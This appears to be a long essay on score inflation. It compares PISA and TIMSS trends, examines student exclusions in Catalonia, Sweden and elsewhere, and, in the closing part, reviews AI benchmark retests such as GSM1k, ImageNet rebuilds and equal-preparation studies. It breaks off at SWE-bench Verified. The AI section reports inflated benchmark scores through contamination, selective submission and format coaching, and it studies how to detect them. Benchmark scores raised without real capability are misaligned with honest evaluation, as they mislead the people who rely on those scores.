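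Even two low-stakes tests can show different gains for the same country. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* reports that American students gained 1.6% of a standard deviation a year on NAEP but only 0.8% on TIMSS. Over ten years, the difference would be about eight PISA points. Chance also affects measured trends, and reardon and colleagues estimate that error accounts for about half the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends. A small gap between a country's PISA and TIMSS gains is therefore weak evidence about whether its PISA gains reflect learning.

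Indonesia's results show how easily a comparison between tests can mislead. Its PISA mathematics score rose from 360 in 2003 to 391 in 2006, while its TIMSS score fell from 411 in 2003 to 397 in 2007. The formula would put the inflation at about 0.45 standard deviations, more than in Texas. But Indonesia's PISA score had fallen to 371 by 2009. Bolden and Tymms note that the PISA trend after 2003 was flat once researchers allowed for changes in students' backgrounds, so there was probably little lasting gain that could have been inflated.

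### Türkiye's science scores

In his foreword to the 2025 results, Schleicher praised Türkiye for raising its science performance by almost 70 points in a decade, "the equivalent of adding more than three years of learning". Türkiye's new entrance exam has rewarded PISA-like reasoning since 2018, so one would expect teaching to the test to have worked there more than in any other country.

The table pairs each PISA score with the TIMSS score of eighth-graders born within about a year of the PISA students. No TIMSS round matches the 2015 PISA students this closely.

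| PISA round | PISA science | Closest TIMSS round | TIMSS science, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 463 | 2011 | 483 |
| 2015 | 425 | – | – |
| 2018 | 468 | 2015 | 493 |
| 2022 | 476 | 2019 | 515 |
| 2025 | 494 | 2023 | 530 |

Schleicher's decade begins in 2015, when Türkiye's score had just dropped by 38 points. Three years later it was up by 43. Aloisi and Tymms report that 95% of changes in countries' scores from one round to the next are within 20 points, so both changes were unusually large. Schools do not normally get that much worse and then recover within six years. Türkiye took PISA on computers for the first time in 2015, which may have lowered the score, and changes in the sample are another possible cause.

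If we start from 2012 instead, Türkiye gained 31 points in 13 years, or about 2.4 a year. That rate is much more believable, because Aloisi and Tymms found that the reforms with the clearest effects raised PISA scores by about two points a year.

TIMSS science scores rose by 47 points over the matching rounds. Both scales began with a standard deviation of 100, so the formula gives 0.31 − 0.47 = −0.16, which does not indicate inflation. In mathematics, the PISA score rose by 13 points and the TIMSS score by 57. But from 2015, the PISA science score rose by 69 points and the TIMSS score by 37, which could suggest that almost half the PISA gain was inflated. The result differs because the PISA science score was low in 2015.

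TIMSS is not a perfect audit test for Türkiye, because eighth-graders take it a few weeks before their entrance exam, when they are revising hard. That revision could raise their TIMSS scores as well as later PISA scores. It can't explain all of the gains, though, because Turkish fourth-graders, who were years away from the exam, gained 20 points in TIMSS science between 2011 and 2015. Better schools may not be the reason either, since Bolden and Tymms cite research in which Türkiye's earlier gains in TIMSS science accompanied rises in families' social and economic status.

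The United Arab Emirates had targets for both PISA and TIMSS. Its eighth-graders gained eight points in TIMSS science between 2011 and 2019, while its PISA science score fell by 14 points between 2012 and 2018. If Emirati schools were preparing students for PISA in those years, the preparation did not inflate the scores.

### A new test without past papers

PISA 2025 also included a new test of computational problem solving, in which students write simple programs and build models on a computer. Because the test was new, no country had old questions to practise. Türkiye scored 12 points above the OECD average in science, but on this test it scored 473, below the OECD average of 500.

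A country might well do badly on unfamiliar tasks if its students had learned PISA's science questions by heart, but it might also do badly if its schools teach little programming. According to the OECD, Finland and the four Chinese regions also did worse than their science scores would predict, and the correlation between the two tests within countries is only 0.76, compared with 0.88 between science and mathematics.

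In the Philippines, by contrast, students scored over 30 points higher on the new test than others with similar science scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that narrow drilling raised Philippine science scores. But DepEd had given the selected students computer training before PISA, which would help more on this test than on any other.

### England's diverging trends

England's PISA mathematics score fell from 529 in 2000 to 493 in 2009, and ministers cited the decline as a reason for reform. But its eighth-graders' TIMSS mathematics score rose from 496 in 1999 to 513 in 2007. Jerrim examined these conflicting trends in 2013 and doubted that the PISA decline was real, because England had moved its PISA testing from spring to autumn and too few schools and pupils had taken part in the early rounds.

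The tests diverged again more recently. England's mathematics score fell by 12 points in PISA between 2018 and 2022 but rose by 10 in TIMSS between 2019 and 2023, the opposite of what teaching to PISA would have produced. The pandemic may have affected the two groups of pupils differently, or England's 2014 curriculum, with its emphasis on knowledge and formal methods, may have suited TIMSS better than PISA.

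England's science scores rose by similar amounts on both tests, with gains of 14 points in TIMSS between 2019 and 2023 and 13 in PISA between 2022 and 2025. Many of the pupils in the 2025 PISA sample came from the same school year as those who had taken TIMSS two years earlier. England had moved its PISA testing back to the spring by 2025, which makes the PISA gain a little less certain, but the similar gains are good evidence that these pupils really were better at science.

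### Why falling averages do not settle the question

The falling OECD average is evidence against widespread score inflation. In 2025 it was the lowest yet in all three subjects, although the science average was not significantly lower than in 2022. The OECD reports that the reading average fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and the mathematics average by 22.

There is also no sign that PISA scores have risen faster than those on TIMSS, a less famous test. Among countries that took part in every TIMSS round, eighth-graders' scores in both mathematics and science rose by 0.23 standard deviations between 1995 and 2015, according to Bolden and Tymms. PISA's average in mathematics stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018, though the two sets of countries differ.

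A falling score can still be inflated. If students' ability falls by 30 points but practice with the format adds 10, the score falls by only 20. Lower effort could also hide inflation by reducing scores. Students in most countries reported trying less hard in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022, and on the short statements that open the reading test, the share who answered quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11%.

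The average could also hide inflation in a few countries. If three of the 35 countries in the OECD's comparison had each inflated their scores by 20 points, the average would be only about 1.7 points too high (60/35). It is better to look at the eight systems that improved in all three subjects between 2022 and 2025. The Emirates and the Philippines gained at least 15 points in each subject, and both governments had made PISA a priority. The next round of TIMSS is in 2027, so nobody can fully check their gains yet.

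### Later education and earnings

Another way to check a score is to see whether it predicts anything outside the test. Canadian researchers followed almost 30,000 students who had taken PISA in 2000. Those with high reading scores at 15 were much more likely to go on to university, even compared with students from similar families. In Denmark, researchers retested some of the PISA 2000 participants in their late twenties, and those who had read well at 15 usually still did.

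Earnings are harder to interpret because, in their mid-twenties, people who stay longest in education have only just started work. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries with higher scores on international tests had faster economic growth between 1960 and 2000. But most of those tests were older than PISA, and countries with good schools often have other advantages.

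These findings are evidence that PISA measures something useful, but much weaker evidence that a gain is real. If one student scores 450 and another 550, and coaching then adds 20 points to both, the second student is still 100 points ahead and still more likely to go to university. The score predicts as well as before, although neither student has learned anything. The Canadian and Danish students also took the first PISA test, before any government had a ranking to react to. To show that a later gain was real, researchers would have to find that students in 2025 did as well afterwards as students with the same scores in 2000.

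### Lost time for other subjects

Teaching to a test can do harm even when the score is accurate. In Chicago, gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which did not count towards promotion or probation. Jacob concludes that schools moved resources towards the subjects that counted, especially for weaker students. Science and social studies scores still rose, so the shift may only have slowed their improvement.

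Other American schools made similar choices. Jacob cites a survey in which Kentucky's elementary teachers spent more time on mathematics or science in the grades where the state tested that subject. The Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, surveyed school districts in 2007, after a federal law required every state to test reading and mathematics. It found that 44% of districts had cut time for other subjects or activities in elementary schools.

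Such cuts narrow the curriculum but do not inflate the mathematics score. The score is inflated if a school drops estimation to make room for computation and people still read the result as a measure of mathematics as a whole. Chicago's schools apparently made both kinds of cuts.

PISA tests reading, mathematics and science, so a government that wanted a better rank would have less reason to neglect science than Chicago's teachers had. History, music and foreign languages would be more at risk. A comparison between PISA and TIMSS could not detect neglect of these subjects, because TIMSS tests only mathematics and science. Researchers would need timetables from before and after a reform, and a test of the subjects that had lost time.

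## Sampling records: which students are left out

A country's average can rise without any change in teaching if fewer of its weaker students sit the test. A comparison with TIMSS may not reveal this, because a country can leave the same kinds of students out of both tests. Sampling records are a better check because they show how many of the selected students took PISA and, for some of the others, why they did not.

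### The rules on who takes part

Students can be missing from PISA through exclusion or non-response. An exclusion is a decision that a student or a whole school should not take the test. Non-response covers students who should have taken it but did not, because the school refused, the parents objected or the student was absent on the day of the test. The OECD's technical standards limit both.

| What the standard covers | Limit |
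|---|---|
| All exclusions together | At most 5% of target students |
| Schools that are remote, very small or otherwise impractical to test | Under 0.5% of target students |
| Schools where every student would qualify for exclusion | Under 2% of target students |
| Students excluded within other schools | Under 2.5% of target students |
| Selected schools that take part | At least 85% |
| Selected students who take part, within those schools | At least 80% |

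A school may exclude a student whose permanent physical disability makes the test impossible. It may also exclude one with a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, if qualified staff confirm that the student cannot follow even the general instructions. Poor command of the test language is a valid reason only if the student is not a native speaker and has been taught in that language for less than a year. Low marks and bad behaviour are not valid reasons.

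Together, these limits let a country meet every standard with results for only about 65% of its target students, if it excludes 5% of students, persuades 85% of schools to take part and tests 80% of the students in them (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80). Countries that fall short of 85% school participation can partly make up the difference with replacement schools. Weighting corrects for some of the non-response, but within a school analysts mostly assume that absent students would have scored like those who came, so the average is still too high if the absent students are weaker.

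PISA does not test teenagers who have left school. In 2015, only 62% of 15-year-olds in Mexico and 83% in Türkiye were enrolled. A country that persuades struggling students to stay in school may therefore lower its PISA average.

### How much exclusions can raise an average

If a country excludes a share p of its students, its average rises by

p × (average of the tested students − average the excluded students would have had)

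The rise is largest when the excluded students are exactly the weakest. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean of the remaining students is then

500 + 100 × φ(z)/(1 − p)

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the lowest 5%, the cut-off is about 336 points, φ(z) is 0.103, and the mean rises by 100 × 0.103/0.95, or about 11 points. For the lowest 23.2%, the cut-off is about 427 points, φ(z) is 0.305, and the mean rises by about 40 points.

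Real exclusions follow ability less closely. A student in a wheelchair or a recent immigrant may be excellent at mathematics, while many weak students have no diagnosis and take the test. If the correlation between students' scores and whatever leads schools to exclude them is 0.5, the rise is about half as large.

| Share excluded | Rise if exactly the weakest are missing | Rise if the correlation is 0.5 |
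|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 points | 5 points |
| 7.9% | 16 points | 8 points |
| 11.1% | 21 points | 11 points |
| 13% | 24 points | 12 points |
| 23.2% | 40 points | 20 points |

The 5% limit is meant to keep the distortion within about five points, which is realistic if the correlation is no higher than about 0.5. Even five points can move a mid-ranked country a few places.

### Catalonia in 2025

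Catalonia's PISA sample is large enough for a separate regional score. In 2022 the region scored below the Spanish average in all three subjects. For 2025, Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia far exceeds that of* (2026) reports that schools excluded 591 of the 2,545 students initially sampled, or 23.2%. Six were excluded for a physical disability, 92 for insufficient command of the language, and 493 for a cognitive, emotional or behavioural disability. Those 493 were 19% of the sample, far too many for all of them to have been unable to follow the test's general instructions.

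In September 2026, the Catalan president, Salvador Illa, gave parliament a chronology of the errors, reported in Catalan News' *PISA errors were 'serious and unacceptable', Catalan president says* (2026). The Higher Assessment Council, the Catalan body then responsible for the tests, briefed the selected schools on 11 March 2025. Illa called the information they received "correct but incomplete" because it left out the 5% limit on exclusions. Testing ran from 31 March to 16 May. On 9 May, Spain's national evaluation institute told the council that exclusions were over the limit and asked it to remind the schools, but investigators could not establish that the warning reached any school.

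The council received up to six technical reports about the problem, the last on 30 May. According to Illa, the council did not tell the education minister or the department's other political leaders, and there is no record of further communication until February 2026, when the director of the region's assessment agency was told about the problem orally. Illa said the agency learned the full scale of the problem in June. *El Govern espanyol va avisar fa més d'un any Educació de l'excés* (Font, 2026) puts that discovery in March and reports that the government then waited four months to inform the public. The education department announced what it called a "technical incident" on 24 July, about six weeks before the OECD published the results.

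The scores would have been good news for Catalonia. The figures below come from Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026).

| Subject | Catalonia, 2025 | Catalonia, 2022 | Spain, 2025 | OECD average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 502 | 477 | 477 | 482 |
| Reading | 473 | 462 | 451 | 461 |
| Mathematics | 474 | 469 | 457 | 463 |

The mathematics gain since 2022 would disappear if the excluded students would have averaged at least 22 points less than the tested students (5/0.232), which is very likely. The gap would need to be 47 points in reading and 108 in science. The science figure is larger than the 85-point gap between students from rich and poor families, so some of the science gain may be real. But these calculations assume that the 2022 sample was unbiased, and nobody knows what the excluded students would have scored.

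The OECD left Catalonia out of its international reports. Spain's education ministry published Catalonia's scores separately from other regions' and warned against comparing them with other places or years. The region of Murcia excluded 13% of its students, also well over the limit, but the OECD kept its results and added a note that they might be too high. By the calculation above, Murcia's exclusions could have raised its score by as much as 24 points.

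The official inquiry found errors of interpretation and oversight, and failures to pass on information. The education department's secretary-general lost her post, and the government opened three disciplinary proceedings. Nobody has shown that anyone excluded students to raise the scores. Junts, an opposition party, accused the government of concealing the problem, but that accusation concerns what officials did after the test.

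However, the government ran the inquiry itself, and a region with disappointing results had a motive to improve them. The best argument that the exclusions were a mistake is that they were so easy to detect. The national institute was counting them during the test, and a result with exclusions so far over the limit was unlikely to pass the OECD's review. Rom Salvador (2026), in *Proves PISA*, reports that experts suspected weak supervision and imprecise instructions to schools, which is consistent with a briefing that never mentioned the limit.

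### Checking samples against national records

Researchers can measure the bias in a sample if they know how the missing students did on another test. In England and Wales, most pupils take GCSEs within a year of PISA. Jerrim used freedom of information requests to obtain the GCSE mathematics grades of the pupils who sat PISA in 2018, and compared them with the grades of all pupils.

In an analysis for FFT Education Datalab, Jerrim found that 41% of pupils in Wales missed a grade C, but only 31% of the Welsh PISA sample did. In England, 28.5% of all pupils and 21.3% of the PISA sample missed a grade 4, the nearest equivalent, according to Tes' *Low achievers ‘excluded’ from England’s Pisa data* (2021). Jerrim estimated that leaving out these pupils raised the average by around 10 points in England and 15 in Wales. Including them would lower England's mathematics score from 504 to about 494,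 close to the OECD average of 489, and Wales's from 487 to 473.

Refusals and absences left students out, as did exclusions. Jerrim found that English schools with weaker GCSE results were more likely to refuse to take part, and about 17% of the pupils selected in participating UK schools were absent or refused. The OECD and the British government had nonetheless described England's sample as representative after an analysis they did not publish.

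The OECD told Tes that it could not confirm the assumptions behind Jerrim's estimate, but could not rule out a small upward bias. It attributed the missing pupils to the behaviour of schools and students, and "certainly not the intention of countries". To work out how far England and Wales would fall in the ranking, Jerrim assumed that other countries' samples were unbiased. If those samples also miss weak students, the fall would be smaller.

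Sweden has better records because every resident has a personal identity number. Its 2018 exclusion rate of 11.09% was the highest of any country in PISA (OECD, 2021). Researchers matched 5,432 of the 5,504 Swedish PISA students to the national register and compared their school results with those of all 106,653 people in Sweden born in the same year. The PISA students were ahead by 0.28 standard deviations in overall grades, 0.21 on the national test in Swedish and 0.19 on the one in English. The researchers converted these gaps to 20 to 30 PISA points, or about a year of schooling.

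Excluding exactly the weakest 11.1% of students would raise an average by only about 21 points, so exclusions alone are unlikely to explain a bias of that size. Another 14% of the selected Swedish students did not take the test, and they were probably weaker than average too. The conversion could also overstate the bias, since grades in 16 subjects partly reflect things PISA does not measure. Recent immigration explains little of the gap, which hardly changed when the researchers removed newly arrived students from the register data.

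*Are the students' scores in PISA valid?* (Johansson, 2020) also concluded that excluding low performers had significantly affected Sweden's average. The Swedish National Audit Office's *The 2018 PISA survey* (2021) criticised the education agency for poor follow-up of the exclusions. The auditors interviewed about a tenth of the school coordinators and concluded that many had misunderstood the rules.

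Exclusions can distort a country's trend when they change between rounds. If a country leaves out the same kinds of students in every round, its scores are too high but the trend is roughly right. In Sweden, exclusions within schools rose from 5.7% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2018, then fell to 6.3% in 2022. The Swedish education agency announced a significant improvement in 2018, and at least part of it may have come from the extra exclusions.

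The evidence for Canada is a simulation. In 2015, some Canadian 15-year-olds had left school, and schools excluded 7.5% of the target students. In addition, 30% of the schools first approached refused to take part, and almost a fifth of the selected students in participating schools did not take the test. As a result, the sample covered only about 53% of the country's 15-year-olds, compared with 92% in Japan and 98% in South Korea.

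Researchers then asked what Canada's reading score of 527 would have been under different assumptions about everyone else.

| Assumed average of the missing 15-year-olds | Canada's reading score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 507 (40th percentile of those tested) | 517 | 10 points |
| 480 (30th percentile) | 505 | 22 points |
| 465 (25th percentile) | 497 | 30 points |

At 517, Canada would have been level with South Korea and Japan, and at 497 it would have been close to the OECD average of 493. The missing students may be weaker, since students in Quebec who missed PISA in 2012 had done worse on the provincial French test than those who took PISA. But the simulation cannot show which row is right, and it includes teenagers outside school, whom PISA never intended to test.

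When too few schools take part, the OECD asks the country to check whether the participating schools differed from the rest. According to the Canadian research, countries passed this check on 21 of 24 occasions between 2000 and 2015. Passing is not strong evidence of a good sample. Some countries compared only a few characteristics, such as school size and funding source, and with about 100 schools even a fairly large difference may not be statistically significant.

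### Exclusion rates elsewhere

Around a quarter of the participants whose data the OECD reviewed exceeded the exclusion limit in 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. Only six countries have the OECD's asterisk for missing a sampling standard, so most participants over the limit appear in the ranking without one.

Scotland's exclusion rate rose from 6.57% in 2022 to 7.89% in 2025, but the reviewers recommended that the OECD use its results without restriction. The Scottish Government points out that Scotland defines additional support needs unusually broadly, covering about 41% of the eligible sample. Scotland's student response rate was 80.1%, just above the minimum, so officials compared the pupils who took part with the full eligible sample. Those who took part had done slightly better at school beforehand, but the differences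 were similar to those in 2022.

Other countries have exceeded the limit for various reasons. Ara reports that Denmark excluded 11% of its students in 2022, partly because more of them had been diagnosed with dyslexia and used electronic reading aids that did not work with the test. Latvia excluded 7.9%, at a time when many students were studying remotely. The OECD kept both countries in its report.

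Exclusions have also become more common in TIMSS and similar studies. Researchers who examined 807 national samples from 1999 to 2019 found that the average exclusion rate rose by about half a percentage point per decade. Countries have less reason to worry about their rank in these studies than in PISA, so the increase may have more to do with how schools diagnose and support students than with competition.

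### China's four selected regions

B-S-J-Z, the four Chinese regions that came first in science in 2025, were also near the top in all three subjects in 2018, FE News reported. They are among the richest parts of the country and had about 14% of its population at the 2020 census. Their score may be accurate for students in those regions, but it is not an estimate for China as a whole.

The choice of regions also affects the trend. The group scored 518 in science in 2015, when it included Guangdong, and 590 in 2018, after Zhejiang replaced Guangdong. Nobody can separate the effect of that replacement from any real improvement.

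China disclosed its choice of regions by listing them in the participant's name, but many readers of a ranking will see only "China". AI developers have a similar freedom to choose which version of a model to submit to a leaderboard. Other participants leave out regions for reasons unrelated to their scores. For example, the OECD notes that Lebanon's 2025 results omit the two governorates most affected by conflict.

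### Accident, permitted choice and gaming

The available evidence points to mistakes in Catalonia and Sweden, where schools did not know or misunderstood the rules and officials failed to correct them. China chose which regions took part, and the OECD permitted this. Denmark went over the exclusion limit, but it gave a reason and the OECD accepted its data. None of these cases has produced evidence of deliberate gaming, in which officials remove weak students to raise the score.

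Schools have gamed other tests this way. Jacob found that Chicago schools placed more students in special education after the city began to penalise schools for low scores, which kept some weak students' results from counting. Those schools were protecting themselves, whereas schools in PISA gain almost nothing from a higher national average, even though they decide which students to exclude. A government that wanted weak students to stay away would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of schools and would struggle to keep the instruction secret.

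A ministry could also benefit without giving instructions, by not questioning doubtful exclusions or following up on absent students. Investigators could not tell from the exclusion rate alone whether this was deliberate or careless. They would need the reason each school recorded for each student, the messages between schools and officials, and a list of the students whom the same schools had exempted from national exams. If a school exempted a student from PISA but not from an ordinary written exam of similar difficulty, it should have to explain why.

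Excluding students can inflate a country's scores even if no teacher there has changed a lesson, so such inflation is not evidence of teaching to the test, whatever the motive for the exclusions.

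## Retests: AI models on new and hidden questions

Retesting AI models avoids the sampling problems that arise in PISA when students are absent or refuse to take part. Researchers can run the same model under the same conditions on a benchmark's public questions and on new questions of the same kind. If the model does worse on the new questions, and they are no harder, its public score was inflated. Education researchers seldom get such a direct comparison, because their audit tests usually differ from the original test in content and scale. But AI researchers have found it difficult to write new questions that are exactly as hard as the old ones.

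### How test questions get into training data

Contamination can come from the page where a benchmark's authors published the questions, from copies on other sites, or from articles about them. Some benchmarks also take their tasks from material that was already online, such as corrections to open-source software. A developer may also add test questions to the training data on purpose. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) points out that related material can leak too, including the wording evaluators use to present the questions and a benchmark's practice questions.

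Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. A search for identical passages alone would miss translated or reworded questions.

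Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they test the model's memory instead. They may ask it to complete a question from the first few words or fill in a part they have hidden. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 guessed hidden MMLU answers in 57% of cases, well above chance. Researchers can also calculate the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of a test, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on.

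None of these methods measures how much the contamination raised a score. One way to find out is to retrain the model without the test material. *FineVision* (2025) reports such an experiment with models that process images and text. Between 2% and 3% of the images in several widely used training collections also appeared in common benchmarks. After researchers removed those images and retrained the models, average scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points. Some of that fall may have come from losing useful training images, but the result suggests that even a small overlap can raise scores.

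A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, by training on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. By contrast, *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes heavy training on a benchmark's tasks as a way to deceive the evaluation.

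Contamination is like a student seeing the exam paper in advance, while training on the test task is closer to coaching or a syllabus written around the exam. New questions of the same kind will detect memorisation of the old ones, but not practice on thousands of similar questions.

### Two image benchmarks, rebuilt

The first major retest tested models that recognise images. ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and CIFAR-10 does the same with very small images in ten categories. By 2019, researchers had been adjusting their models to do well on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both tests to check the results. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, producing 10,000 images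 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
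| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

original score − new score = effect of tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. If tuning were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had had more time to adjust them to the old images. On ImageNet, however, the scores closely followed the line

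new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would therefore score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. The lead grows from 10 points to about 11, so the progress on the old test was real.

The remaining explanation is difficulty. Like the original ImageNet team, Recht and colleagues paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. On average, 73% of workers had picked each image in the new test set. When Recht and colleagues built another set from the images that workers picked most often, with an average of 93%, the models scored about two points higher than on the original test. The two new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, yet scores on them differed by 14 points.

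The study could not rule out that tuning had lowered every model's new score by the same amount. It also provides little evidence about contamination, because most of these models learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas language models learn from whatever their developers collect. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) conclude from ImageNet that individual scores fluctuate and that rankings are more reliable when they stay stable across many evaluations. That conclusion applies less well to language models.

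### New school mathematics problems

GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, was one of the most popular benchmarks of mathematical reasoning in 2024. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new version, GSM1k, without help from AI. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Reviewers discarded those with doubtful answers or other faults, then removed more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205 problems.

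The two tests seem to be about equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two AI models whose training text all predated GSM8K, and so could not have included it, also each scored about the same on both tests.

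Zhang and colleagues then tested models from many developers between April and July 2024. The largest fall was eight percentage points.

| Developer | Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
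| Google | Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

For a model that scores about 80%, the margin of error on the gap is about three points, so the figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus are consistent with no inflation. Google, Meta and Mistral each had a smaller model with a clear gap and a larger one with little or none.

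Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. Leaked answers also add less to a strong model's score. If a model can solve 93% of the problems without them, memorising every answer could add only seven points. So a small gap at the top of the table is good evidence that the score is accurate, but weak evidence that the training data were clean.

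The ranking changed more than ImageNet's had. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained specifically for mathematics, ranked 12th of the 63 models on GSM8K, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, but 20th on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues found similar falls among several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. But even the models with inflated scores could solve problems they had never seen. Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost six points and still got half of the new problems right. Kentucky's reading gains, by contrast, had disappeared on the audit test.

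To find out whether memorisation caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text, given all the text before it, and c is the number of characters. Using c allows comparison between models that divide text differently. Models that gave the test a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but there were many exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it gave the test a relatively low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they gave the test a very high probability and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

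Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also inflate scores by collecting training data similar to the benchmark, or by training several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best on it. Their employer, Scale AI, runs leaderboards with hidden questions, so it has an interest in showing that benchmarks with public questions are unreliable. Their finding that the leading models had little or no gap is more convincing because it goes against that interest.

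### Giving every model the same preparation

In a study first released in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined a benchmark's effect on training by giving every model the same preparation and then comparing the scores again, rather than by changing the questions. A school could do something similar by putting all its pupils through the same exam course before ranking them.

They tested 56 models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. Around then, developers had begun to mention practices such as including question-and-answer data in general training. To compare models of different sizes fairly, the study estimated each model's accuracy A from

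A = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

C is the computation used in general training, c₀ is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, α is how fast they rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same C.

The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and by 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and both leads shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point.

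The ranking of developers changed too. On the original scores, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models and the older Pythia models. After the same preparation, none of the three families was better than the others for the same amount of computation.

Evaluators usually score ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without showing the model a list of options. They check which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the same questions both in this format and with the options listed, which helps to separate knowledge from familiarity with the format.

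| Test | Newer models' lead without a list of options | Lead in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice lead after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models were better than the older ones at choosing from a list, but apparently had no more scientific knowledge. Koretz would call this kind of improvement coaching. Contamination cannot easily explain it, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats.

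The mathematics result is harder to interpret because a model that trains on 600,000 worked problems probably learns some mathematics. The older models may therefore have caught up in ability as well as in familiarity with the test. If so, the newer models' earlier lead partly reflected a real difference in ability. But the study shows that developers could gain most of that lead with little extra training, so the lead is a poor guide to how good their general training was.

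Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found another weakness in the method: its result depends on the training material. One small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark varied by over 16 points depending on which collection its 1,000 training examples came from. Wang and Heckel therefore developed a form of preparation that needs only one question with a known answer. After practising on that question, the model answers each remaining benchmark question several times and is rewarded for giving its most common answer.

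They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math models and on versions that other teams had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In those teams' own reports, the 7-billion-parameter versions beat the original model by an average of 27%. After the same preparation, that lead almost disappeared, though one version that had learned from the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

The preparation uses the benchmark's own questions, so models could score higher by memorising them. Wang and Heckel checked for this by preparing models on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost identical, which rules out memorisation of particular questions, but the practice may still have made the original model better at mathematics.

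### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

By 2025 the leading models were solving nearly all of GSM8K, and developers competed more on realistic programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks from twelve open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault or missing feature, along with the code as it was before programmers fixed it. It succeeds if its changes pass automatic tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after experts checked the tasks, and most major developers came to report their scores on it.

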